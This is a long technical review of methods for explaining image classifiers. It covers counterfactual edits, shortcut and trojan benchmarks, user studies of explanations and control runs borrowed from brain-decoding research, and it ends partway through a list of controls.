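| Method | Square: flips | Square: gain | CelebA-Blond: flips | CelebA-Blond: gain | Camelyon17: flips | Camelyon17: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 5.0% | 41.8% | 12.5% |
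| DiME | 8.0% | 69.1% | 19.5% | 16.0% | 49.5% | −3.9% |
| FastDiME | 6.9% | 66.3% | 8.4% | 13.1% | 34.6% | 15.3% |
| SCE | 92.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% | 23.4% | 43.0% | 22.2% |
| DiDAE | 81.9% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 58.3% | 35.0% |

DiDAE has the highest gain on the two real datasets, and SCE has the highest on the artificial one. Its lead on Camelyon17 is uncertain because DiDAE's gain varied by about 10 percentage points between runs and SCE had only one run. DiDAE is also much faster, producing 47.8 edits per second on Square compared with about 0.02 for SCE.

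DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in the 2025 study and 69.1% in the 2026 study, although its edits seem to have been about equally good in both. In 2025, it flipped 31.9% of the images and 28.4% of those flips transferred, so about 9% of all images had a transferable flip, compared with 8.0% in 2026. The gain must therefore depend heavily on details of the repair procedure, and a low gain in one study is weak evidence against a method. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable edits may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset, so a high gain doesn't show that most of the edits were informative either.

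They also point out that their other scores can't detect an adversarial pattern that works on every classifier trained on the same data. To check for such edits, they drew sixteen CelebA photographs at random and showed every method's results for all of them. SCE, which had the best transfer score, often flipped the decision by painting masks and textures over the face. DiME and ACE made changes that were hard to see. DiDAE usually changed the hair colour or the person's sex convincingly, but the decision often stayed the same, because the classifier relied on both and the unedited feature still favoured the original class. The benchmark itself favours DiDAE on several scores, though not on the gain, because the network that measures which attributes changed on CelebA learned from the same labels as DiDAE's directions.

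In most of these experiments, the researchers used a network to judge each edit. In one variation, they instead looked at collages of before-and-after pairs and judged each direction as a whole. On Square, this worked as well as the network, with a gain of 80.1% compared with the network's 79.2%. On CelebA-Blond, the gain fell from 32.7% with the network to 20.9%, because single directions mixed several attributes.

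DiDAE can also search for a shortcut by ranking the directions in its dictionary by how many verified flips they cause. Bender and colleagues tested this on images that each contained about four three-digit numbers. The classifier had to detect the number 128, and 713 tended to appear with it in the training images. The directions for 128 and 713 ranked first and second out of roughly a thousand, and no other direction caused a verified flip.

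For the classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, the planted water jet also ranked first. After repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, and only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, as expected if the repair reduced reliance on the jet. However, the researchers had planted this shortcut by selecting training images with the same dictionary direction that the ranking later recovered. So the test could show that the ranking works when the dictionary contains the shortcut, but not how often a dictionary will contain it.

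### Repair with and without generated images

Delzer and Bender compared several ways to repair biased classifiers in nine settings, eight with planted or strengthened correlations and one with a natural correlation. They deliberately kept data scarce. The planted settings had 800 training images, with only eight for each of the rarest combinations of class and shortcut. There were two of these rare combinations in "symmetric" settings and one in "asymmetric" settings. The natural setting, Follicles, contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size predicts their stage of development but doesn't define it.

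The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations. The third column shows the best result from four methods that don't generate images. In most rows, the best method was penalising the slope of the logit along the shortcut's concept vector, and in the last two it was retraining the final layer on a balanced subset.

| Setting | Before repair | Best without generated images | With SCE edits |
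|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |

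Repair with SCE edits did best in six of the nine settings. In the asymmetric Camelyon17 setting, it did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The comparison is not entirely even because the methods in the third column received the correct shortcut label for every image, whereas SCE did not need these labels but sent its edits to a teacher trained on data without the correlation. A real project might have no such teacher. Bender is also the first author of the SCE study, so this is not an independent replication.

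In practice, someone repairing a classifier rarely has labels for the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps instead of generating images. SpRAy computes a heatmap h_i for each training image and measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example as exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²). It then groups images with similar heatmaps, assuming that each group reflects one way the classifier reaches a decision.

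SpRAy produced reliable groups only for Squares. In the symmetric smile setting, it put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, and only six of them belonged there. It produced no usable groups for blond hair. The researchers knew what they were looking for and tuned the method extensively, so someone without that knowledge would probably do worse.

But assigning every image to the right group is harder than noticing that a shortcut exists. Heatmaps of single portraits highlighted the watermark even though the clustering couldn't separate the few exceptions from the rest.

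### A planted bias of adjustable strength

Researchers can plant the same shortcut at several strengths to check whether a method responds in proportion. Xing, Rasal and colleagues did this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), using classifiers for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the X-ray view, which can predict the disease because patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-ray taken lying down, with the beam entering from the front instead of the back.

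The generator takes as inputs the X-ray view, the patient's age and sex, and whether effusion is present. It learns to convert compressed X-rays to random noise and back. To change the view, it converts an X-ray to noise using the true attributes, then converts the noise back with only the view changed. It receives no gradients or scores from the classifier under study, so it can't search for adversarial changes to the X-ray.

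The researchers simulated ten levels of correlation between view and effusion, and measured how often changing the view changed the classifier's prediction. This rate rose from 11% with no planted correlation to 47% at the strongest level, and its rank correlation with the planted level was 0.94. The classifiers' AUC on real images (the probability that a random X-ray with effusion scores higher than a random one without it) stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten levels, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the growing reliance on view.

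The 11% baseline at the lowest level of bias may include some natural reliance on the view, but the generator probably contributes too. In a separate evaluation, another classifier recovered the original effusion status from 72.6% of X-rays when the generator changed the view, compared with 80.7% when it changed the sex and 82.7% when it changed the age. Changing the view therefore seems to disturb the signs of effusion too. A fixed generator would make such errors at every level of bias, so they can't easily explain the rise.

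Xing and colleagues then added X-rays with altered views to the training data. Under the strongest bias, 11.5% of predictions changed, compared with 59.3% for an untreated classifier. Duplicating the rare combinations or using standard augmentation, such as cropping and rotation, did not keep the rate near its unbiased level. But the researchers used the same kind of edit for training and measurement, so some of the improvement may only reflect the classifier learning to give edited images the same label as the originals. Accuracy on real X-rays with rare combinations would be better evidence that the training fixed the classifier.

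This design works only when someone already suspects the view. It measures reliance on a named feature and would not discover an unnamed one.

### Triggers hidden in an ImageNet classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared methods that generate images with methods that don't, using planted *trojans*. A trojan is an association between a trigger and an unrelated class. The researchers planted twelve in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more epochs on ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabelled:

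- Four triggers were small patches. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork led to "cicada" and a doughnut to "spoonbill".

The patches worked in 92% to 98% of cases and the styles in 82% to 100%, but the objects worked in only 31% to 43%. Some patches and styles worked on only one class of image. A green star, for example, made the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan but had no such effect on images of other things. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a routine test might not have raised suspicion.

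The first part of the study tested 16 attribution methods, which produce heatmaps, on images that already contained a trigger patch. It scored each method by how well its heatmap correlated with the area the patch covered. Most of the methods did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier. They would do worse in real use, because users wouldn't already have images containing the trigger.

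The second part tested nine methods, seven existing and two new, that construct triggers without being given any images containing them. Four were versions of activation maximisation with different rules for keeping the image natural. Another optimised the pixels of a patch directly. For each trojan and method, the researchers made 100 images, kept the ten that best met the method's objective, and measured how much these helped people identify the trigger.

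The best existing method adjusted an image generator's internal representation until the resulting patch pushed many different photographs towards the target class. Its success is some evidence that a generative prior helps people recognise what a search has found. One of the two new variants trained the generator to produce many such patches. The other, SNAFUE, searched for natural images to paste in, because even a recognisable generated patch may work through a hidden pattern rather than what people see in it.

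Casper and colleagues concluded that methods that construct triggers achieve more than heatmaps with less, but have much room for improvement. However, they tested whether heatmaps overlapped with a patch, and whether constructed images helped a person name it. A person could still spot an emoji from a heatmap that covers only part of it.

A public competition later used the same benchmark. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries that aimed to help crowdworkers identify trojans. The entries set a new record, but the organisers still considered it challenging to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

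### Agents that propose and test features

A language model can also run the investigation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024). The agent receives a classifier and a class such as "vase". It can look at the highest-scoring real photographs, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the classifier's response. When it reaches a conclusion, such as "vases score higher with flowers in them", a second model writes prompts for images with and without the suspected feature. If the scores of the two sets don't differ enough, the agent revises its hypothesis and tries again. It usually finishes within two to four rounds.

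To evaluate it, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with 18 types of dependence. Each classifier combined an existing object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute, so the shortcut was built in rather than learned. A bird detector that depended on beaches, for example, gave the normal detection score if the bird was on a beach and a reduced score if it was somewhere else. With this design, the researchers could set the strength of each dependence and know with unusual certainty what the classifier relied on, apart from mistakes by the attribute checker.

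One alternative to SAIA generates no images and describes what the highest-scoring real photographs have in common. A second is an agent that can generate images but never checks its conclusions, and a third runs ten such agents and keeps the best answer. A language model compared each description with the true one. When the dependence was strong, it preferred SAIA's description over each alternative's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. It therefore preferred descriptions based only on real photographs about four times in ten, so generating and editing images gave a modest advantage in this test.

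Li and colleagues also made ten classifiers that depended on two attributes. Five needed both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five needed only one of the two. SAIA found both attributes for four classifiers in the first group and one in the second. The agent without self-checking never found both. The researchers think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one sufficient attribute, a difficulty that also affects masking one region at a time.

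The agent also did worse when the planted dependence went against common associations, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues attribute this to biases in the language model, which limit the hypotheses it generates. They add that the results depend on the quality of the generated images, especially for rare concepts. A newer language model and image generator might reduce both problems.

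### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Most of these benchmarks use one planted shortcut at a time, and one that is easy to describe. Performance tends to fall as the images become more complex. SCE's gain in the 2025 benchmark was 93.4% for a plain background, 69.6% for a copyright tag and 22.0% for the colour of tissue from different hospitals. Trojans also tend to be associations that the classifier has learned very strongly. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may rely a little on each of many features, and a method's success rate on a single strong shortcut is weak evidence of how well it would work in that case.

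Knowing the shortcut in advance also lets researchers choose a dictionary that contains it, train a teacher that ignores it, and recognise it in a faint edit that would mean nothing to someone who didn't know it. They can compute the dominant rate only after naming the two competing features. Li and colleagues' classifiers depend only on attributes that a vision model can detect from a short description or that belong to standard demographic categories, so none of them relies on a pattern without a name.

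Few of the experiments check for false alarms. Nearly every classifier has a shortcut, so a method that always identified the background as the shortcut would do very well on Square. The X-ray study is an exception. The first classifier in its series was trained without the planted correlation, and 11% of that classifier's predictions still changed.

Even a dataset with a carefully planted shortcut can contain others that the experimenter did not intend. When Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps for Camelyon17, the clearest group consisted of images with a black bar across part of the picture. The bar came from one hospital and, by chance, appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, SpRAy often grouped portraits by background colour instead of sex. The researchers had no labels for either feature and did not test how much the classifiers relied on them. A method that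 pointed to the black bar would have counted as a failure in this benchmark, even if the classifier used the bar.

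## Studies of what people learn from the images

An edit can show the right feature and still leave a viewer with the wrong idea of the classifier. Scores such as the dominant rate come from networks that measure what changed in an image, so they don't measure whether people notice the change or what they conclude from it. To learn this, researchers have to show people the images and ask them questions about the classifier.

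### Two synthetic animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They wrote a program called Two4Two that draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The classifier has to tell them apart by the position of one pair of legs, which is further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. When the legs are in a narrow middle range, the two animals are equally likely, so the classifier can benefit from using other features.

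The researchers linked two features besides the legs to the class, colour and the shape of the blocks. When the legs were ambiguous, Peekies tended to be blue and Stretchies red, so colour helped to tell them apart. The blocks tended to be cubes on obvious Peekies and spheres on obvious Stretchies, but their shape was random when the legs were ambiguous, so it added no information beyond what the legs gave. Background colour and posture had no connection with the class.

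The program can redraw an animal with one attribute changed, so Sixt and colleagues could directly measure how much the classifier relies on that attribute. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in logit changes explained by a straight-line fit to the attribute changes.

| Attribute changed | Decisions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
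| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

They counted the first three as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, because changes in posture or background raised the logit about as often as they lowered it.

In the main study, each participant saw 50 images in one of three arrangements:

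- *Sorted grid.* Unedited images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, according to the classifier's logit.
- *Counterfactuals.* The same layout, but each row showed one animal edited to give five different logits.
- *Concepts.* Rows of images with highlighted regions. Each row stood for a direction in a middle layer that correlated with the logit, though only weakly (0.21 to 0.34).

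The researchers recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees. The participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. After the researchers excluded people for copied answers or serious misunderstandings, 192 remained. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Arrangement | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
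|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

People did clearly better with the grid than with the concepts. More than 80% of those who saw concepts thought the background mattered. Some complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, so it could have meant colour, shape or posture.

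The difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). It was also smaller than the difference between two groups who saw the same kind of grid. In a preliminary study, 43 people using the grid scored 73.4%, about seven points below the grid group in the main study.

### An explanation without a separate generator

One might blame a result like this on the generator, but here the classifier was its own generator. It was an invertible network φ that turns an image x into features z, followed by a linear head with logit w · z + b. To edit an image, Sixt and colleagues computed

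x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw),

which changes the logit by exactly α(w · w). The network sets some numbers aside on the way to z, and the inverse puts them back unchanged. The edited image therefore passes the re-encoding check by construction. No second network could add a feature of its own or fail to draw one that the classifier used. The images still gave people little overall advantage over looking at sorted examples.

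Even with an exact inverse, however, correlated attributes can change together. The researchers trained another network to measure how much the edits changed each attribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position moved by 0.66 on average and block shape by 0.62, although changing shape alone had less than a quarter of the effect on the logit that changing leg position had. Shape probably moved this much because it was correlated with leg position in the training data, which the classifier was also trained to model. This did not make participants' answers wrong, because they only had to say whether shape mattered, but it would have misled anyone trying to judge how much it mattered.

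The edits also changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on average. In their written answers, 29 people reported no change in the background and 21 noticed one. Twelve of those 21 concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine dismissed the change as too small to matter.

Whether those 12 people were wrong depends on the answer key, because changing the background or the posture alone did alter the classifier's output a little. If the key had marked all five attributes as relevant, the counterfactual group would have scored about 65% and the grid group about 54%. But that key would make a poor test, because someone who answered "relevant" every time would score 100%. It would be better to ask people how much each attribute matters and in which direction.

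Counterfactuals did help with the two attributes that affected the classifier most. Everyone who saw them identified the legs, and 82% identified colour, compared with 59% of those who saw the grid. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, but both remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Counterfactuals probably helped with colour because each row shows the same animal changing colour as the classifier's answer changes. In the grid, colour was only a tendency across different animals, and most people who expected every image to fit the rule missed it. One participant rejected colour because both kinds of animal included blue ones.

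The grid also had an advantage that it would not have in practice, because the questions named the five attributes to check. Nobody supplies such a list for photographs of birds or lungs, so edits might be more useful there for suggesting what to look at.

### Real photographs and feature visualisations

Sorted examples also did well against feature visualisations, the images that activation maximisation produces. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested units of Inception-V1, with visualisations made by a standard method that uses hand-made rules. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more.

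Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% of the time with real photographs as the examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one image that strongly activated the unit, the scores fell to about 65% for a visualisation and 73% for a photograph. Units that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

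The task favors photographs because people can succeed at it by matching images on overall resemblance. Someone who thinks a unit responds to smiles, when it actually responds to the copyright tag, will still usually pick the right photograph, because tags and smiles also occur together in the new photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict a unit's activation, but a person can predict it correctly without knowing what causes it.

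Several of the same researchers therefore designed a test that involves an intervention. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. If visualisations isolate the cause of a unit's response, they should give people an advantage in this task.

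In experiments with 323 crowdworkers, visualisations had almost no advantage over other kinds of examples. Accuracy was about 67% with visualisations, between 66% and 67% with other kinds of examples, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%. Photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch helped no more than the other examples, which suggests that the task limits how much any example can help. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they often could not cover just the feature that mattered. Accuracy also varied greatly between units, and tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects.

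Neither study tested images from a modern generator. People rated Zhou and colleagues' diffusion-based visualisations as clearer than earlier ones, but someone can find a picture clear without being able to predict what a unit will do.

### Images that show what does not matter

A counterfactual for the tagged portraits might change only the tag, so it would not show that the classifier ignores hair, age and lighting. An *alterfactual* instead changes the picture as much as possible without changing the classifier's decision or the picture's distance from the decision boundary.

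In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) trained a GAN to produce alterfactuals and counterfactuals for a classifier of ankle boots and sneakers. For alterfactuals, the training loss rewards low similarity to the original image and penalises any change in distance from a boundary fitted to the classifier's last hidden layer. The alterfactuals changed the colour of a shoe or the width of a boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft.

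The researchers divided 131 people aged 18 to 29 into four groups, who saw no explanation, counterfactuals, alterfactuals or both. Each person predicted the classifier's decision on eight shoes, half of which it had misclassified. Both groups that saw alterfactuals did significantly better than the group without explanations, but the group that saw only counterfactuals did not (p = 0.26). The group that saw only alterfactuals also did better than the group that saw only counterfactuals (p = 0.042), though this difference would not be significant after correcting for the six possible comparisons. The group that saw both did better than the counterfactuals-only group too (p = 0.006), and that difference would still be significant after the correction.

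These predictions may be a poor measure of how well people understood the classifier, because the explanations could give away the answer. The researchers used only alterfactuals that kept the classifier's decision and counterfactuals that reversed it, and participants knew the definitions. If a counterfactual looks like a boot, the classifier must have classified the original as a sneaker. Someone could get every answer right this way without learning which features matter. This makes it more surprising that counterfactuals alone gave no significant benefit.

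Mertes and colleagues asked participants which features influenced the classifier, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. People who saw no explanations also did well, probably because they already knew how boots differ from sneakers. The answer key was also uncertain, because the researchers based it on their own experience and two heatmap methods. Satisfaction with the explanations was about the same in every group that saw them, so it did not indicate which ones helped.

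If people see explanations only while learning and are then tested on new images, the explanations can't give away the answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of saliency maps in which 1,150 participants saw explanations during a short training phase, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images. Uninformative explanations made people worse at this than no explanation, so a misleading image can do harm. Heatmaps aren't an easy alternative to generated images, because in the user studies that Bender and colleagues cite, they helped people judge a model's decisions no more than the nearest training examples did.

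### Few studies of diffusion counterfactuals

Few user studies have examined diffusion counterfactuals so far, and most of those from 2025 and 2026 do not measure how well people understand a classifier. None appears to have repeated the Two4Two experiment with a diffusion model.

The clearest positive result comes from a study that taught people to tell two classes of image apart. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) encodes a photograph with CLIP, adds the difference between the average encodings of the two classes, and generates an edited version of the photograph from the result. Three groups of ten people studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group studied ordinary images of both classes, and the other two watched videos of an image turning into its edited version.

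| Study material | Simulated black holes | Monarch and viceroy butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Edits from the best earlier method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Edits from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The gains are large, though their exact sizes are uncertain with ten people per group. They show that people can quickly learn a subtle difference from before-and-after images if the edits are good enough. No classifier guides these edits, so people learned how two sets of images differ. When Chiquier and colleagues edited pictures of one grass into another that grows in a wetter climate, the background changed more than the plant. The edit would look the same whether or not a classifier used the background.

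Other studies ask people to judge the images. Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers whether a generated picture matched the highlighted region of a real one. They also asked how well text reports reflected a gender bias planted in a classifier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) compares edited pictures with Grad-CAM heatmaps and images from StylEx. In one example, the edit changed a bird's beak, while the heatmap highlighted both beak and wing. The edit makes it easier to see what changed, but does not establish that the classifier relies on beaks. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists assessed the images for realism and clinical plausibility.

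In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) also say there are few user studies of counterfactual methods. Their experiment used lists of features instead of images. Giving some of the 64 participants control over how the program generated counterfactuals did not improve their measured understanding and made the task more demanding. Participants who had no control rated their own understanding highest.

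### Lay participants and experts

Most of these participants were lay people with a few minutes of training. Knowledge of neural networks alone might not have helped them much. People familiar with such networks did no better than others in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment. Two of the researchers did only 1% to 6% better than the crowdworkers in the patch experiment.

But an expert would rarely use these images only to answer a multiple-choice question. An engineer who noticed the faint background change in Two4Two could recolour the background alone and run the classifier again, which the participants could not do. An edit that suggests one wrong feature and one right one may still be useful to someone who can test both.

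Some uses require less understanding of the classifier. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person can replace the teacher network that decides which edits to use in repairing a classifier. The person mainly needs to know the subject well enough to judge, for example, whether a face is still smiling. The experiments include a control that accepts edits at random, to check that any improvement comes from the person's judgement and not just from the additional images.

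People may recognise that a classifier is biased and still judge it fit for use, as participants did when Sixt and colleagues asked them in pilot studies.

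## Control runs with the classifier's information removed

Suppose a generated image seems to show that a smile classifier relies on the copyright tag. The image is weak evidence if the same method would often produce an equally convincing one for a classifier that ignores the tag. A *control run* measures how often this happens by repeating the whole procedure with the classifier's information removed or replaced. Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain activity have the same problem and seem to have gone further with such controls than most researchers who explain classifiers.

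### Pictures from shuffled brain data

In these experiments, people look at photographs while a scanner measures activity at thousands of points in the brain, called voxels. A regression predicts features of the photograph from the voxel values, and a generator turns the predicted features into a picture. Recent text-guided methods predict CLIP encodings of the photograph's captions, along with other features, and use a diffusion model as the generator. The resulting pictures often look very similar to the photographs.

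Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two of these methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both were developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which many test photographs closely resemble training photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues also tried them on Deeprecon, which was designed to have different object categories in training and testing. The pictures still looked realistic but matched what people had seen much less closely. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that were very different from the shapes. An older, simpler method gave faithful results on both datasets.

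The researchers then removed the brain's information by shuffling the measured values across the test photographs, separately for each voxel. Every voxel kept the same set of values, but the pattern assigned to a photograph was no longer related to that photograph. StableDiffusionReconstruction had generated five pictures per photograph and shown the one most similar to the original. With this selection rule, the shuffled data still gave convincing pictures.

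One reason is that the dataset is less varied than it seems. It has about 30,000 brain samples per person, but the captions fall into only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. If a generator made five attempts at each photograph, each time picking at random from 40 equally common scenes, at least one attempt would show the right scene for about 12% of photographs.

The regression also limits what the generator can receive. Its prediction for brain data x has the form

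ŷ = Σ α_i(x) y_i,

where y_i is the feature vector of training photograph i. Different brain data change the weights α_i, but the prediction is always a mixture of training features. When Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole cluster out of training, such as skiing, the predictions for its photographs moved towards other clusters, and the share assigned to the correct cluster was often 0%. A common score in this field asks whether the prediction is closer to the features of the correct photograph than to those of another test photograph. This score often stayed above the chance level of 50%, so it can look good even when a method fails to identify the category at all.

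They also tested the generator alone by giving it the true features of each photograph. The text-guided methods produced images that had the right subject but didn't match the photograph. These methods therefore could not have reproduced what the person saw, even if the features had been decoded perfectly from brain activity.

### How little signal the pictures need

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much brain signal these methods use. They inserted a linear map g_L that compresses the voxel values x to L numbers before the rest of the method, f, receives them. The aim is to find the map that maximises

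Σ s(f(g_L(x_i)), y_i),

where y_i is now the photograph itself and s measures its similarity to the reconstruction. In practice, they trained the map to predict the features that the generator takes as input.

Brain-Diffuser normally uses about 14,000 voxels. The table shows its performance with 50 numbers as a share of its full performance. The table also lists approximate scores for two other runs, one with random noise in place of the brain data and one with the photograph's true features. DreamSim is a learned measure of perceptual similarity, and SSIM compares local structure.

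| Similarity measure | Performance with 50 numbers | Score from random noise | Score from true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 75% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 95% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| SSIM | 100% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pixel correlation | 89% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The 50 numbers were also partly redundant, since about 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. The noise run matters most for interpreting published scores. For example, a CLIP similarity of 0.70 is only 55% of the way from the score with noise to the score with perfect features.

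BrainBits shows that much of the pictures' detail comes from the generator, and that a new method can produce better pictures without extracting more from the brain. It does not show that the pictures are unrelated to the brain, because 50 well-chosen numbers can still describe a photograph in some detail. The same bottleneck could go between a classifier's representation and a conditional generator. If images made from 50 numbers were as good as images made from all 2,048, the generator would not be using most of the representation, though the classifier might still retain the unused information.

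The analogy with brain decoding has limits, because brain recordings are noisy and expensive, whereas a classifier always returns the same representation for the same image and can be run on as many images as researchers need. They can train a generator on a million pairs of images and representations, run the re-encoding check on every result, and change the classifier's weights to see what happens. This removes some of the difficulties of brain decoding, but it does not weaken the generative prior. It also makes control runs much easier, so researchers have less reason to skip them.

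### What a convincing image is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, state the problem using Bayes's theorem. Let T mean that the claim is true, and C that the method produces a convincing image. Then

P(T | C) / P(not T | C) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | not T)].

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For a method that usually works, the hit rate is close to 1, so the ratio depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Modern generators tend to raise the false-alarm rate because they are trained to make plausible pictures whether or not the claim is true.

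For an invented example, suppose that 20% of smile classifiers trained on tagged portraits rely on the tag. For 90% of these, an explanation method produces images in which the tag clearly changes. If it also does so for 2% of the classifiers that ignore the tag, then seeing such images should raise our belief from 20% to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 92%.

If the false-alarm rate is 60%, belief rises only to about 27%. The images could look the same in both cases, so we could not learn which figure is right by studying them more closely. The method with the 60% rate is still useful when the tag does *not* change, because belief then falls to about 6%.

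Estimating a low false-alarm rate takes many control runs. If a method gives no false alarms on 20 classifiers that ignore the tag, its true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate a convincing image would raise belief that a classifier uses the tag only to 62%. Lowering the limit to 2% takes about 150 runs with no false alarms. Generating more images for the same classifier is a poor substitute, because if the generator adds bold tags when they tend to appear with smiles, it will repeat that mistake across a hundred images.

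Selection raises the false-alarm rate too. If each attempt has a probability γ of giving a false alarm, and someone makes m independent attempts and shows the best, the rate becomes

1 − (1 − γ)^m.

In the example, choosing the best of five images raises the chance of getting a convincing image by luck from 2% to 9.6%, and belief after seeing a convincing image falls from 92% to 72%. With the best of twenty, belief falls to 43%. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore argue that a control has to repeat the whole procedure, including any selection. The control with shuffled brain data did this by also choosing the best of five.

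They also explain why polishing an image adds no information. Everything a method learns about a classifier comes from the representations, gradients or outputs that it records. If the image depends on the classifier only through this record, and the viewer's judgement depends only on the image, then

I(T; record) ≥ I(T; image) ≥ I(T; judgement),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A sharper picture can help a viewer notice a tag that blur would have hidden, so less information is lost at the last step. But it cannot reveal more about the classifier than the record already contained. Running the classifier on the finished image is different, because this is a new measurement and adds to the record. Verified flips can therefore provide evidence that realism cannot.

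The choice of test can matter more than the quality of the images. In an illustrative example by Kamitani and Shirakawa, genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If the test is instead to pick the right photograph out of 100 candidates, genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, a ratio of 90. Passing the first test would raise a 20% belief that a reconstruction is genuine to 21%, while passing the second would raise it to 96%.

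To run an identification test for explanations, a researcher could show someone the images made for several classifiers and ask which classifier relies on the tag. FeatInv's cross-model comparison was a loose version of this, and the match rates hardly distinguished the source classifier from the others. The scoring also has to be independent of the method. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite images built from decoded CLIP features. These images passed a two-way identification test about 75% of the time when CLIP features were also used for scoring, although their pixel correlation with the originals was close to chance. Similarly, if a method searches for an image with a given representation, a good re-encoding score mainly shows that the search succeeded.

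### Four controls for a classifier

Researchers can replace the classifier's weights, its representations, the classifier itself or the generator. Several studies from earlier sections ran one of these controls or something close to it:

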